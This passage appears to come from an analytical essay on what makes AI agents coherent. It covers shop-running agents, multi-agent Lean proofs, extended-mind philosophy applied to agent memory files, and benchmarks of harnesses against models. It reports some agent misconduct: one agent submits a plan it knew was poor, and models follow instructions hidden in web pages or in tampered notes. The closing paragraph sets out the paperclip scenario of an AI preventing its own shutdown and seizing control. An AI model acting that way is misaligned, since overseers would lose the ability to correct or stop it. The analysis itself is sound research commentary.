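Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and decided whether to grant requests to treat customers leniently. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items halved. But the manager approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop an item's full price. Anthropic suspects the shop started making money despite its manager.

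The two agents ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots. When a customer asked to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both were ready to agree until a staff member pointed out that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. A second opinion from the same model adds little when both opinions are wrong for the same reason. ZenML's *Multiagent AI Systems in Production* reports that a later Anthropic study also found that agents tended to make the same decisions as one another.

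A third agent, which designed and sold T-shirts and other branded goods, was more successful. Anthropic thinks this was partly because it had a clearly separate job, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink.

### Teams of up to a thousand agents

Clear roles also seem to matter in larger teams. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with well-defined requests and results. They do worse as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

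In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents completed a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. According to Anthropic, the work took 11 days and included 29,500 intermediate theorems. Early attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped cooperating effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform that showed how each statement depended on smaller ones and which of these were ready to prove.

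In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe a second run without that platform or a researcher directing the work. One lead agent divided the task among 999 helpers, which used a shared database to claim tasks and leave notes. The harness sent the lead 19 reminders of how much time remained, each encouraging it to keep going. The team finished in 28.7 hours and wrote a proof one-seventh as long as the first. But it had a considerable head start, with a list of 59 intermediate milestones and 47 smaller results that the earlier agents had proved.

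Lean rejects an invalid proof however many agents agree with it, so a failed attempt takes time but doesn't damage the rest of the project. In a running total, by contrast, a mistake carries into later totals. But Lean can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. In the first run, according to Anthropic's technical report, the agents checked one another's statements themselves. In the second run, they received the main statements and definitions at the start.

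Programming can offer similarly clear tests. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000, and the compiler can build the Linux operating system from its source code.

Agents that share what they find can also do better than the same number working alone. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, tested this on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar problems. A team that communicated through a shared folder solved as many problems as a group of independent agents four times its size. The agents had no assigned roles, so a hierarchy isn't always necessary. Park and colleagues caution that independent agents may do better when computing power is limited or there is no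 clear measure of progress.

Communication and voting therefore suit different situations. Voting needs independent attempts, which agents can't provide if they read each other's notes. A shared folder spreads bad ideas as easily as good ones, so it probably helps most when the agents can use an outside test to tell them apart.

### Whether a check is a commitment device

The three-agent harness partly resembles a commitment device. The generator agrees to a standard before it has any faulty work to excuse, and it can't later decide for itself whether that work passes. The second Fermat team's agents worked under stricter limits: they had no internet access, and another program checked every command before it ran. Like the ropes around Ulysses, these limits would have held whatever the agents tried to do.

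Ulysses asked his crew to tie him up, whereas the developers imposed the pricing procedure on Claudius and the restrictions on the Fermat agents. These constraints are closer to an airline's ban on smoking than to a smoker's deposit. Elster made a similar point about constitutions, which often bind people other than those who wrote them. The generator comes nearer to binding itself, because it proposes the tests it will have to pass, but the harness requires it to propose some and the evaluator can require others.

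A commitment device also protects what a person wants now from what she expects to want later. An agent that praises a broken game may just be a poor judge of games, and may have been one before it began the task. An outside check can catch the mistake whether or not the agent's judgment has changed, so the success of such checks is not evidence that agents experience anything like temptation. A failed stage also need not work as a penalty. The savers in the Philippines lost money when they defaulted, while the generator receives a list of faults, which is useful even if failing means nothing to it.

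None of these agents was offered a restriction on its later choices. Claudius could set itself reminders, but a reminder leaves every option open. A proper test would let an agent give up a tool for the rest of a task, or hand the final decision to another agent, with some disadvantage to itself. An agent that could foresee its lapses should accept the restriction mainly on tasks where it would otherwise go wrong. The experimenters should also offer it a restriction with no possible benefit, since many of the gym members who signed up to exercise more also signed up to exercise less.

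## Deciding whether a support is part of the agent

Trollope's diary helped him finish his novels, and a feature list helped Anthropic's agents build a large app over many sessions. Trollope might have been much less disciplined without his diary, so perhaps the discipline belonged to him and the diary together, although most people would say he was a disciplined man who used a diary. Philosophers have argued about similar cases since the 1990s, mostly ones involving memory and belief.

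### Otto's notebook

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) starts from the computer game Tetris, where players rotate falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Rotating a shape by 90 degrees mentally takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Pressing a button to rotate it on screen takes about 300, including the time to select the button, so players often press it just to find out whether a shape will fit. If a brain implant did the same rotation, we would count it as part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers argue that we should treat the button the same way, since the two cases seem to differ only in where the rotation happens.

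Under what philosophers call the parity principle, something outside the head is part of thinking if it does a job that we would readily accept as part of thinking inside the head.

Clark and Chalmers extend this to beliefs with a second example. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he always carries a notebook and writes down whatever he learns. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook and walks there too.

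Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the entry guides his actions as her memory guides hers. If he had written 51st Street by mistake, he would have walked there, although his brain might have been exactly the same until he looked.

In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark answers the objection that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook. He replies that one could equally say Inga believed only that the address was in her memory. We don't describe her that way because she uses her memory without thinking about it, and Otto is just as used to his notebook.

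Clark and Chalmers don't count every handy source of information as part of someone's mind. They pick out four features of Otto's notebook:

- It is always there, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
- He can get the information easily.
- He automatically trusts what he finds.
- He consciously accepted the information in the past, and it is there because he did.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure about the last condition, since people may acquire some beliefs without noticing. The first three conditions already exclude a good deal. Clark rules out a book in his home library. He also rules out a search engine on his phone, because people don't automatically trust what they find with it.

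### A tool or a part of the mind

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, mock this argument by asking why a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 and answering, "Because it was coupled to the mathematician." Two things can interact closely without one being part of the other. A nerve makes a muscle contract, but it isn't part of the muscle.

Adams and Aizawa think we first need to know what makes a process mental. They propose that a mental process must involve content that doesn't depend on convention. The words "53rd Street" in Otto's notebook mean something only because people have agreed on how to use them, whereas his thoughts have meaning without such an agreement. But they admit that psychology has no well-established theory of what counts as cognitive.

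Clark answers by imagining Martians whose brains store pictures of printed words and read them when needed. We would call this memory, even though the words get their meaning from convention. The example seems right, but it shows only that a mind could contain conventional symbols, so Otto's notebook might still be just a tool. Clark has also suggested that close coupling shows whom a process belongs to. A blog post, *Notes on Clark's Review 4* (2010), replies that something can belong to a person and still be a tool.

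Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, argues that minds depend heavily on outside things without containing them. Similarly, economic conditions in Germany in the 1920s help to explain the invasion of Poland, but they weren't part of the invasion.

Rupert also argues that the fourth condition creates a dilemma. If the condition is dropped, Otto would count as knowing every listed phone number, as long as he could easily call directory enquiries and trusted the operator. If it is kept, a conscious act inside Otto's head determines what he believes, so it is more natural to see the notebook as something his mind uses. Clark and Chalmers could accept that this inner act is special, but would then have much less reason to prefer their description to Rupert's.

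Another objection is that human memory doesn't work like a notebook. Popple (2026), in *The Write Kind of Memory*, points out that people reconstruct the past each time they remember it. If a friend adds a detail to a story from years ago, Inga's recollection may change. She is also surer of some memories than others, while Otto's notebook presents an old lunch and the museum's address in the same way. Popple argues that this reconstruction helps people generalise from experience, and that the errors it causes are therefore part of what memory is.

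Wheeler (2011), in *In Search of Clarity about Parity*, had already answered a simpler version of this objection, which is that people recall the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, while a notebook shows no such pattern. Wheeler replies that we should imagine the notebook's job being done inside a head and ask whether it would count as memory there. On this view, parity doesn't require an outside aid to copy the details of human memory.

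Popple thinks reconstruction is essential to memory, so this reply doesn't fully answer the objection. But Clark mentions people who can recall a page by inspecting a photograph-like image of it. If someone's image never changed, we would surely still say they remembered the page. Rupert's objection therefore seems stronger than Popple's.

### From belief to the will

Heath and Anderson apply the idea of an extended mind to self-control. They conclude that "human rationality is heavily scaffolded", so people do badly when an experimenter removes their usual supports. They therefore don't read experiments on inconsistent choices as proof that people are irrational. In their view, many people who seem to have great willpower have arranged their lives so that they seldom need it.

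They sort the ways of avoiding procrastination into four groups, which move outward from the mind to the surroundings and other people.

| Kind of strategy | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct psychological | Sees the task differently | Aiming for three pages a day instead of a whole book |
| Self-management | Works around a weakness | Washing the dishes to avoid the worse job of cleaning the oven |
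| Environmental | Rearranges her surroundings | Putting running shoes in front of the coffee maker |
| Social | Involves other people | Accepting a deadline, or letting a spouse nag |

The first two groups are fairly limited, since people have only so many ways to manage their own thoughts. They can change their surroundings in many more ways, which Heath and Anderson divide into triggers, chutes and ladders. A trigger is a cue that starts a routine, such as the shoes by the coffee maker. A chute makes a good action easier to begin. The Schröder House, built in the Netherlands in 1924, had a fold-down chair and a desk with stationery and stamps by the entrance, so that its owner could answer letters as soon as she opened them. A ladder makes a bad action harder to begin, such as deleting the bookmarks for time-wasting websites.

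Heath and Anderson point out that first- and second-year college students procrastinate far more than the general public, but that this is weak evidence of how they work in other settings. Many have just lost their parents' supervision and their usual place to study. This fits the view that self-discipline depends on a person's situation as well as their character, though students also differ from the general public in age and in the work they have to do.

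They add that people rely on many supports they did not create. When television stations stopped broadcasting at midnight and the buses stopped running, people needed less self-control to go to bed.

Later evidence has weakened one of their arguments. Like Holton, they rely on experiments, in their case by Roy Baumeister and colleagues, suggesting that using willpower depletes it, and they infer that modern life could exhaust it. The 23-laboratory replication found almost no such effect. Kathleen Vohs led another test in 36 laboratories with 3,531 people. Its main analysis, published in 2021, found an effect size of d = 0.06, which could be due to chance.

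The rest of their case doesn't depend on the idea that willpower runs out. Running shoes by the coffee maker can help someone who forgets to run. In a 2012 study by Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues, people with more self-control reported weaker desires and resisted them less often, which fits the idea that they avoid temptation instead of fighting it.

But supports for the will don't meet Clark and Chalmers's conditions as well as Otto's notebook does. Otto automatically accepts what he reads, whereas Ulysses begged his crew to untie him. A commitment device is useful precisely when the person it binds no longer agrees with it. If such a device can be part of someone's will, a support doesn't always need automatic trust to count as part of the agent.

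### An AI agent's memory file

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares a harness's stored files to a notebook, the context window to working memory and the weights to long-term knowledge. It adds that a system may have abilities that the model alone lacks. *The Library Theorem* (2026) argues that a model with an indexed file system is a different cognitive system, not just a model with a tool. Finding one entry among a million could take a million steps if the model reads them in turn, but only about 20 with a sorted index, because each step halves the number of entries left.

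The simplest case is a memory file that the harness adds to the prompt at the start of every session. It meets the condition of constant availability better than Otto's notebook does, because Otto can forget to bring his notebook. A store that the model has to search can fail to do what Otto's notebook does, because the model may never consult it. In Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote daily summaries but never retrieved them.

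A file in the prompt is also easy to access. For other stores, *Memory in the Loop* (2026) uses speed to decide whether they are part of the agent. A store inside the agent's own program responds in about 100 microseconds, so using it hardly interrupts a step of reasoning. A networked store takes about 100 milliseconds, so the paper treats it as an outside service. Even a fast store counts as part of the agent only if the agent's loop consults it.

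Clark and Chalmers would probably give speed less weight. They imagine Inga's friend Lucy, whose brain retrieves memories less efficiently, and say she still has those beliefs. They would hesitate only if she had to struggle and often failed. By that standard, a quick search that returns an outdated price is worse than a slow one that finds the right note.

Automatic trust is harder to assess. Models can follow instructions hidden in a web page, so they don't reserve their trust for their own notes. They can also ignore text in their context window and answer from their training instead. *The Library Theorem* holds that a model that bypasses its files this way isn't an extended system.

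Engineers often don't want an agent to trust its notes automatically. Anthropic's coding agents start each session by running the app, whatever is written about it in the progress file. Running the app makes the agent more reliable but the file less like Otto's notebook, so a support can work better when it meets the condition of automatic trust less fully.

The condition of past endorsement is circular when applied to an agent's progress notes. The notes come from earlier sessions, so if the agent is a single run of the model, a different agent wrote them. If the agent is the whole series of sessions, it did write them, but the stored files are much of what makes those sessions one agent. We would then have to assume that the files are part of the agent in order to show that they are.

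Nobody knows whether a model consciously accepts anything, and its user may have written some of the file. We could drop the requirement of conscious acceptance, as Clark and Chalmers consider doing, but Rupert's objection about the phone directory would then apply on a larger scale. The agent might count as believing every web page that it could easily fetch and would trust.

A harness resembles human memory more than a notebook does in how it selects and rewrites information. *Externalization in LLM Agents* describes a harness that stores the history, keeps it current and selects what is relevant, while the model interprets it. Otto has to find the right page himself, whereas Inga's brain brings the address to mind for her. Compaction also rewrites the record during normal use and can lose or distort details. That is closer to the reconstruction Popple describes, although Inga's memories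 can change whenever she recalls them, while a harness usually compacts only when the context window is nearly full.

### Shared files and shared weights

In *The Narrow Mind*, Gertler imagines Otto has a twin, Ingo, who also has Alzheimer's. They share one notebook, and each trusts the other's entries as much as his own. If the notebook were part of both minds, a single entry would be one belief held by two people. Gertler finds this troubling because we normally think each person has special access to their own beliefs. In another case, someone secretly replaces Otto's notebook for an hour with a copy that gives the wrong address, and Otto can't tell.

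Gertler concludes that, strictly speaking, the mind contains only what a person is thinking or feeling at the moment. On this view, even Inga's memory of the address is not part of her mind until she recalls it. Clark and Chalmers consider the view extreme because it excludes most of what we ordinarily say people believe.

The case Gertler imagines is routine for AI agents. In the second Fermat project, 999 helpers left notes in one shared database. Anyone with access to an agent's memory file can copy it to another agent or change a line between sessions. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had slipped into his notebook, but they don't answer. An AI agent would be even less likely than Otto to notice such an entry, because Otto still has some memories of his own.

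Many runs can also use the same weights at once. Suppose one run is building tax software and another is building a game, each with its own progress file. If someone swapped all their files between sessions, each run would take up the other's project. Otto would still be recognisably himself with a stranger's notebook, because he would keep his character and older memories. The two runs share the same character and training, so only their files and current text distinguish them as long-term agents. We therefore have more reason to count the files as part of the agent than to count the notebook as part of Otto.

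However, a model may not treat its notes as its own. Otto can recognise his handwriting, while a model receives its notes as tokens like any other text. Harnesses label some text by source, and developers train models to give a user's instructions more weight than text from a tool. But a note read from a file often arrives as tool output, just as a web page does.

It isn't clear whether models trust a note more because they wrote it. In the trading simulation, several models continued the drift in a transcript from GPT-4o mini, which suggests that they don't reliably tell their own past from another model's. This is weak evidence, because the transcript presented the trades as the models' own, and a person might also believe a well-forged diary.

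### Treating the system as a unit

We can attribute coherence to the whole system of person and notebook without deciding whether the notebook is part of the person's mind. Similarly, a relay team's finishing time belongs to the team rather than to any one runner, and nobody infers from this that one runner is part of another.

Both sides in the philosophical debate need the same information to predict behavior. Rupert denies that Otto's notebook is part of his mind but accepts that we can't properly understand Otto's thinking without considering how he uses it. Anyone trying to predict where Otto will walk tomorrow would therefore want to read the notebook. Likewise, Claude Opus 4.5 left features half-finished when it had only compaction, and worked more steadily with a feature list and a progress file. Someone who considered only the model would not have predicted that difference.

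*Write Things Down* (2026), from the technology newsletter Stratechery, considers the argument that artificial general intelligence arrived in early 2025 with Claude Code, in the form of a harness rather than a model. Claude Code wrote many notes to files and could read them later, so it could stay on task and return to old work. This crudely simulated continuous learning without changing the model's weights.

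The essay itself rejects this conclusion. It defines general intelligence as AI that learns continuously, and its author describes getting bad advice on a home server from a model whose knowledge of memory prices was months out of date. That seems a fair objection, since a file can give a model the new price without changing its weights. It is also hard to separate the harness's contribution from the model's by date, because both were improving at the same time.

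Treating the system as a unit also helps decide who or what is responsible when something goes wrong. In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher argue that thinking extends across a system only if the system as a whole takes responsibility for what its activity means. Few AI agents clearly pass this test. An agent that finds a bug and marks a feature as failing corrects its own records, but a person usually has to answer for the result.

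We don't have to decide whether a support is part of the agent to find the cause of a failure. After a plane crash, investigators can examine the pilot, the checklist and the cockpit alarms without settling whether the checklist was part of the pilot's mind. Similarly, we can trace the mistake of Summer Yue's email agent to a faulty summary, whether or not the summary was part of the agent.

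## Testing how much coherence comes from the model and how much from the harness

Engineers can find the cause of a single failure, such as the deleted emails, by reading the record of what the agent did. To learn how much a model and its harness each contribute in general, they have to run experiments that change one and leave the other alone. A sound experiment goes as follows:

1. Fix the tasks, the tools and the scoring in advance.
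2. Run every model with every harness, including the simplest one in which a model can attempt the tasks at all.
3. Remove one component at a time from the full harness, which engineers call ablation.
4. Repeat every combination several times.
5. Record what each run cost and how it failed, as well as whether it succeeded.

A model without a loop or tools can explain how to fix a program but can't edit the file, so the tests have to include at least the simplest harness. In these experiments, a model "alone" usually means a model in a minimal loop.

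Repeating each task matters because the same agent can pass on one attempt and fail on the next. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, runs each task six times. In its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Luck also affects the overall score, so an agent with an even chance of passing each of 50 tasks could easily score anywhere from 36 to 64 per cent if it tried each one once.

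A success rate alone doesn't measure coherence, because agents also fail for lack of skill. A coding agent that writes a faulty sorting routine gets the same score of zero as one that loses track of what it is building. Telling these failures apart requires counting how often the agent leaves work half-finished, undoes its own changes or stops early.

### Why no single split is correct

Suppose researchers test a weak model and a strong one, each alone and with a full harness, and get these invented results:

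| | Alone | With harness | Gain from harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| Strong model | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| Gain from better model | 40 points | 20 points | |

The harness adds 30 points with the weaker model but only 10 with the better one, so no single figure describes its contribution. This happens when the harness and the better model prevent some of the same failures. Similarly, an alarm helps someone who forgets half her appointments far more than someone who rarely forgets one.

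Moving from the weak model alone to the strong model with the harness gains 50 points. If the researchers add the harness first, they credit it with 30 points and the better model with 20. If they upgrade the model first, they credit it with 40 and the harness with 10. Averaging over both orders gives 20 points to the harness and 30 to the model. Economists call these averages Shapley values, after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed them in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation among several players.

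The averages add up to 50, which is convenient for dividing credit, but they are a poor guide to decisions. A company that already uses the strong model should expect to gain 10 points from building the harness, not 20.

The size of the difference also depends on the scale used. The harness prevents 30 of the weak model's 80 failures per 100 tasks (38 per cent) and 10 of the strong model's 40 (25 per cent). As a share of failures prevented, the harness still helps the weak model more, but the difference looks much smaller.

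### Comparing working harnesses

In February 2026, METR compared Claude Code and Codex with the two harnesses it normally uses, ReAct and Triframe. Many people expect Claude Code and Codex to get more out of a model than a simple harness does, because Anthropic and OpenAI have put so much work into them. ReAct is a bare loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Before each step, Triframe makes extra calls to the model to get advice, propose several actions and rate them, then carries out the highest-rated one.

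METR measured each agent's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. It then bootstrapped the results, recalculating them on many random samples of its data. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the samples, so neither was clearly better. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5 per cent, so Triframe looked better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

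The agents' mistakes were more revealing. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help to a user who didn't exist. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code wrote a four-step plan, realised at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. Claude Code instructs models to keep to-do lists for long tasks, and METR suspects that Opus 4.5 was reluctant to untick a finished item. If so, the list kept the agent following a plan that no longer made sense, just as people sometimes stick to if-then plans for too long.

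*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, which Vats and Golev presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, also found small differences in success between harnesses. They ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. For either model, changing the harness moved the pass rate by at most 8 percentage points, or four tasks, and all but the largest gap could have been due to chance. But one harness used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another.

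Agents also failed in different ways depending on the harness. Failures in Goose mostly involved faulty reasoning. Agents in OpenHands had trouble checking their work or reached the limit on turns, and those in OpenCode tended to idle until time ran out. Each pattern appeared with both models, so it probably came from the harness. A pass rate doesn't distinguish an agent that idles, and so has stopped pursuing its goal, from one that reasons badly but may still be pursuing it.

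Other comparisons have found much larger effects. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a paper's results from its code and data. The researchers who run it built a general harness, CORE-Agent, so that they could compare models on equal terms. In December 2025, Nicholas Carlini told them that Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code. They checked and agreed, and published these scores in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*:

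| Model | With CORE-Agent | With Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | about 42% |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Compared with Opus 4.1 on CORE-Agent, switching only the harness lowers the score by about 9 points, and so does switching only the model to Opus 4.5, but switching both raises it by 27. Averaged over the two possible orders, each change adds about 13.5 points, even though each lowers the score on its own. The benchmark has only about 45 tasks, so each 9-point loss is four tasks and could be chance. The 36-point gap between the two harnesses with Opus 4.5 is 16 tasks, which is very unlikely to be chance.

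The researchers later raised Opus 4.5's score with Claude Code to 95 per cent, mainly because the automatic grading had rejected correct answers. They did not publish a corrected score for CORE-Agent, so it is fairer to compare the original scores of 78 per cent with Claude Code and 42 per cent with CORE-Agent.

### Five models on the same questions

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models in three harnesses on 139 questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The first harness was a ReAct loop. The second split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. The third had the model write a plan without using tools and then carry it out from a fresh prompt. The table gives the gap between each model's best and worst harness, leaving out runs affected by a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models.

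| Model | Gap on easier questions | Gap on harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 points | 6 points |

Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness. Among the Claude models, the prediction held for the easier questions but not the harder ones, where Opus scored 84 per cent with the planner, actor and rater and 56 per cent with ReAct. Counting the faulty runs as failures reduces Opus's gap from 28 points to 14. The gaps also slightly exaggerate the harness's effect, because each is the difference between the best and worst of three noisy scores, which would differ even if the harnesses were equally good.

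A more serious problem is that the ReAct loop had different tools, including a web browser instead of a search tool, so its low scores may reflect its tools as well as its structure. The other two harnesses had identical tools. On the harder questions, Gemini scored 86 per cent when it worked from its own written plan and 75 per cent with the planner, actor and rater, though the margins of error overlap. Haiku scored only 23 per cent on the easier questions when it worked from a written plan, well below its results in either of the other harnesses, so a structure that suits one model can evidently be bad for another.

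Starace also counted how often an agent reached the right answer after a tool had returned an error, which is closer to a measure of coherence than the overall score. On the harder questions, agents did so in 38 per cent of such runs with ReAct, 57 per cent with the planner, actor and rater, and 51 per cent with the written plan. A rater may detect an error that the actor would ignore, and a written plan may still be usable after a failed step, but Starace didn't test either explanation.

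All five models ran without step-by-step reasoning. A model that reasons before it acts may do some of its own planning, so these harnesses might matter less in ordinary use.

### Why the results differ

The CORE-Bench researchers suggest two reasons why Opus 4.5 scored so much higher in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered a stronger one. METR's result fits the second explanation better. If Opus 4.5 were especially good in Claude Code, it should have done better there than in ReAct, a simple loop with much less elaborate instructions. It didn't, so CORE-Agent was probably lowering its score. However, the two tests used different tasks, so tuning may still have contributed.

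METR's tasks may also have disadvantaged Claude Code and Codex. People mostly use these harnesses interactively and check the agent's work as it goes, while METR's agents work without any human input. METR thinks the agents might do moderately better if their instructions urged them not to give up early.

How much a harness helps also depends on the difficulty of the task. It can't add much when the model already answers nearly everything correctly, or when the task is far beyond the model. It can help most on tasks in between, which would explain why Opus 4.7 was so sensitive to the harness only on the harder questions.

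These tests all compare one harness with another, not with no harness. Claude Code and ReAct both give the model a loop, tools and a record of its work so far, so a tie between them doesn't show that Opus 4.5 could manage without these. The tasks were also short or self-contained enough that an agent rarely had to resume a project from another session's notes. The results therefore provide very little evidence about how much feature lists and progress files contribute.

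Removing a component shows its effect more clearly. When Fan and colleagues removed planning from their harness, only the weakest of four models solved significantly fewer problems, a result similar to the invented example. But their full and reduced harnesses also had much in common.

### Removing parts as models improve

Anthropic ran informal removal tests on the harness with a planner, a generator and an evaluator. The engineer who built it first cut it back drastically and tried several new ideas at once. The results got worse, and it was hard to tell which of the missing parts had mattered. The engineer then removed one part at a time.

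| Component | With Opus 4.5 | With Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Context resets | Dropped | Not used |
| Building in stages, one feature at a time | Used | Dropped |
| Planner | Used | Kept |
| Evaluator | Checked every stage | Checked the app at the end |

Sonnet 4.5 had wrapped up early, but Opus 4.5 seldom did, so it could work in one continuous session with automatic compaction instead of resets. With Opus 4.6, the engineer also stopped dividing the work into stages, and the generator worked coherently for more than two hours on the music program. The whole project took about four hours and cost $124.

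The planner was still useful. Without it, the generator started building without first specifying what the app should include, and the result had fewer features. The evaluator was now a waste of money for some tasks that had been at the limit of Opus 4.5's ability, because Opus 4.6 could do them reliably. It still caught faults in harder work.

Anthropic dropped the parts of the harness that had helped the model keep going and kept those that provided a fuller specification and a separate judge. This suggests that newer models need less help to stay coherent over a few hours, but the evidence is only modest because one engineer judged the results, and the task and the model both changed between versions. Opus 4.6 might have built a better music program if it had worked in stages. Testing this would require running both models with and without the stages on the same tasks, several times each.

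Removing parts one at a time can also make useful parts look useless. Suppose a harness has a feature list and a progress file, and the agent can use either one to see what work remains when a new session starts. It succeeds 70 per cent of the time with either or both, and 40 per cent with neither. Removing just one has no effect, but an engineer who concludes that both are unnecessary and removes them will lower the success rate by 30 percentage points. Averaging the effect of removing each part over both orders of removal gives 15 points for each.

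Anthropic expects the useful harness designs to change rather than disappear as models improve. Starace's results on the harder questions are consistent with this. If people give each new model more ambitious work, some tasks will always be at the edge of its ability, though different supports may help with them.

### When training takes over from a support

Developers can sometimes train a model to do what a harness used to do. OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and described it as its first model trained to work across several context windows by compacting its own history.

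A model that has learned to compact its history is more like a person who has learned to take better notes than like Heath and Anderson's merchants, who can now calculate without an abacus. The model still needs software to clear its context window and insert the summary, and the summary is still text outside its weights.

Opus 4.5's steadiness near the end of its context window is closer to the merchants' skill, since Anthropic could remove the resets. But the merchants learned by using the abacus, and there is no evidence that Opus 4.5 improved through practice with resets. Other improvements in training may have removed the weakness.

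Training a model in a particular harness could also make it more dependent on that harness. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* points out that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI can tune their models to their own harnesses, which gives them an advantage over outside developers.

Researchers can distinguish these outcomes by testing a model with and without the support, before and after training. Suppose a model succeeds 40 per cent of the time without a to-do list and 60 per cent with one. If training raises both scores to 65, the model no longer needs the list. If training raises the score with the list to 80 but leaves the other at 40, the model has become better at using the list and now loses 40 points without it instead of 20. The score with the list rises in both cases, so researchers can't tell which has happened from tests in the usual harness.

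### What a time horizon measures

METR calculates a time horizon by estimating how long each task takes a skilled person and then fitting a curve to the agent's results. The curve has roughly this form,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

where t is the time the task takes a person, H is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the agent has an even chance. With H at two hours and b at 1, it would complete 80 per cent of half-hour tasks, 67 per cent of one-hour tasks and 33 per cent of four-hour tasks.

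In March 2025, the longest tasks AI models could finish were ones that take a person about an hour (a measure called the "time horizon"). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results, published on 20 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

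The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than any one model's horizon. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives horizons of about five hours for Opus 4.5 and 12 for Opus 4.6, but the margin of error for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. Faisal adds that most of the human times in METR's updated set of tasks are estimates.

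Increasing the time horizon by the same factor doesn't always represent the same amount of progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI agents. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

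METR publishes time horizons under the names of models, but it tests each model together with a harness. For each new model, METR tries out harnesses on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a suitable one and fixes obvious problems. The result is roughly the best performance METR could get from the model with limited effort. Starace notes that METR's original paper treats its figures as reasonable lower bounds, because better preparation can make a very large difference. METR had spent two to three weeks of engineering time tuning harnesses for two of the models, and less on the others.

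Some of the rise in time horizons could therefore come from better harnesses. METR's comparison with Claude Code and Codex suggests that this share is small, at least among harnesses that already work. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it also found that moving to new testing software explained relatively little of the change in its estimates (METR, 2026). But the margins of error are so wide that small differences between harnesses are hard to detect. At the current rate of growth, a harness that lengthened the time horizon by half would have the same effect as about two months of progress.

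A time horizon describes how long a task takes a person, so a horizon of a working week also doesn't mean that an agent can work towards a goal for a week. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. Long tasks do require some coherence. METR's typical example is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. But an agent can also lengthen its horizon by making fewer mistakes at each step. The tasks have clear goals and criteria for success, so they mainly test whether an agent can finish what it was given, not whether it would keep to its goal under the kind of pressure in Arike and colleagues' trading simulation.

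## What this means for the dispute over coherent, misaligned AI

An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. In the best-known example, a paperclip company asks a very capable AI to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI works out that people might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, so it makes sure that they can't. Money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal, so even an AI whose goal was only slightly wrong could have a reason to take control from people.

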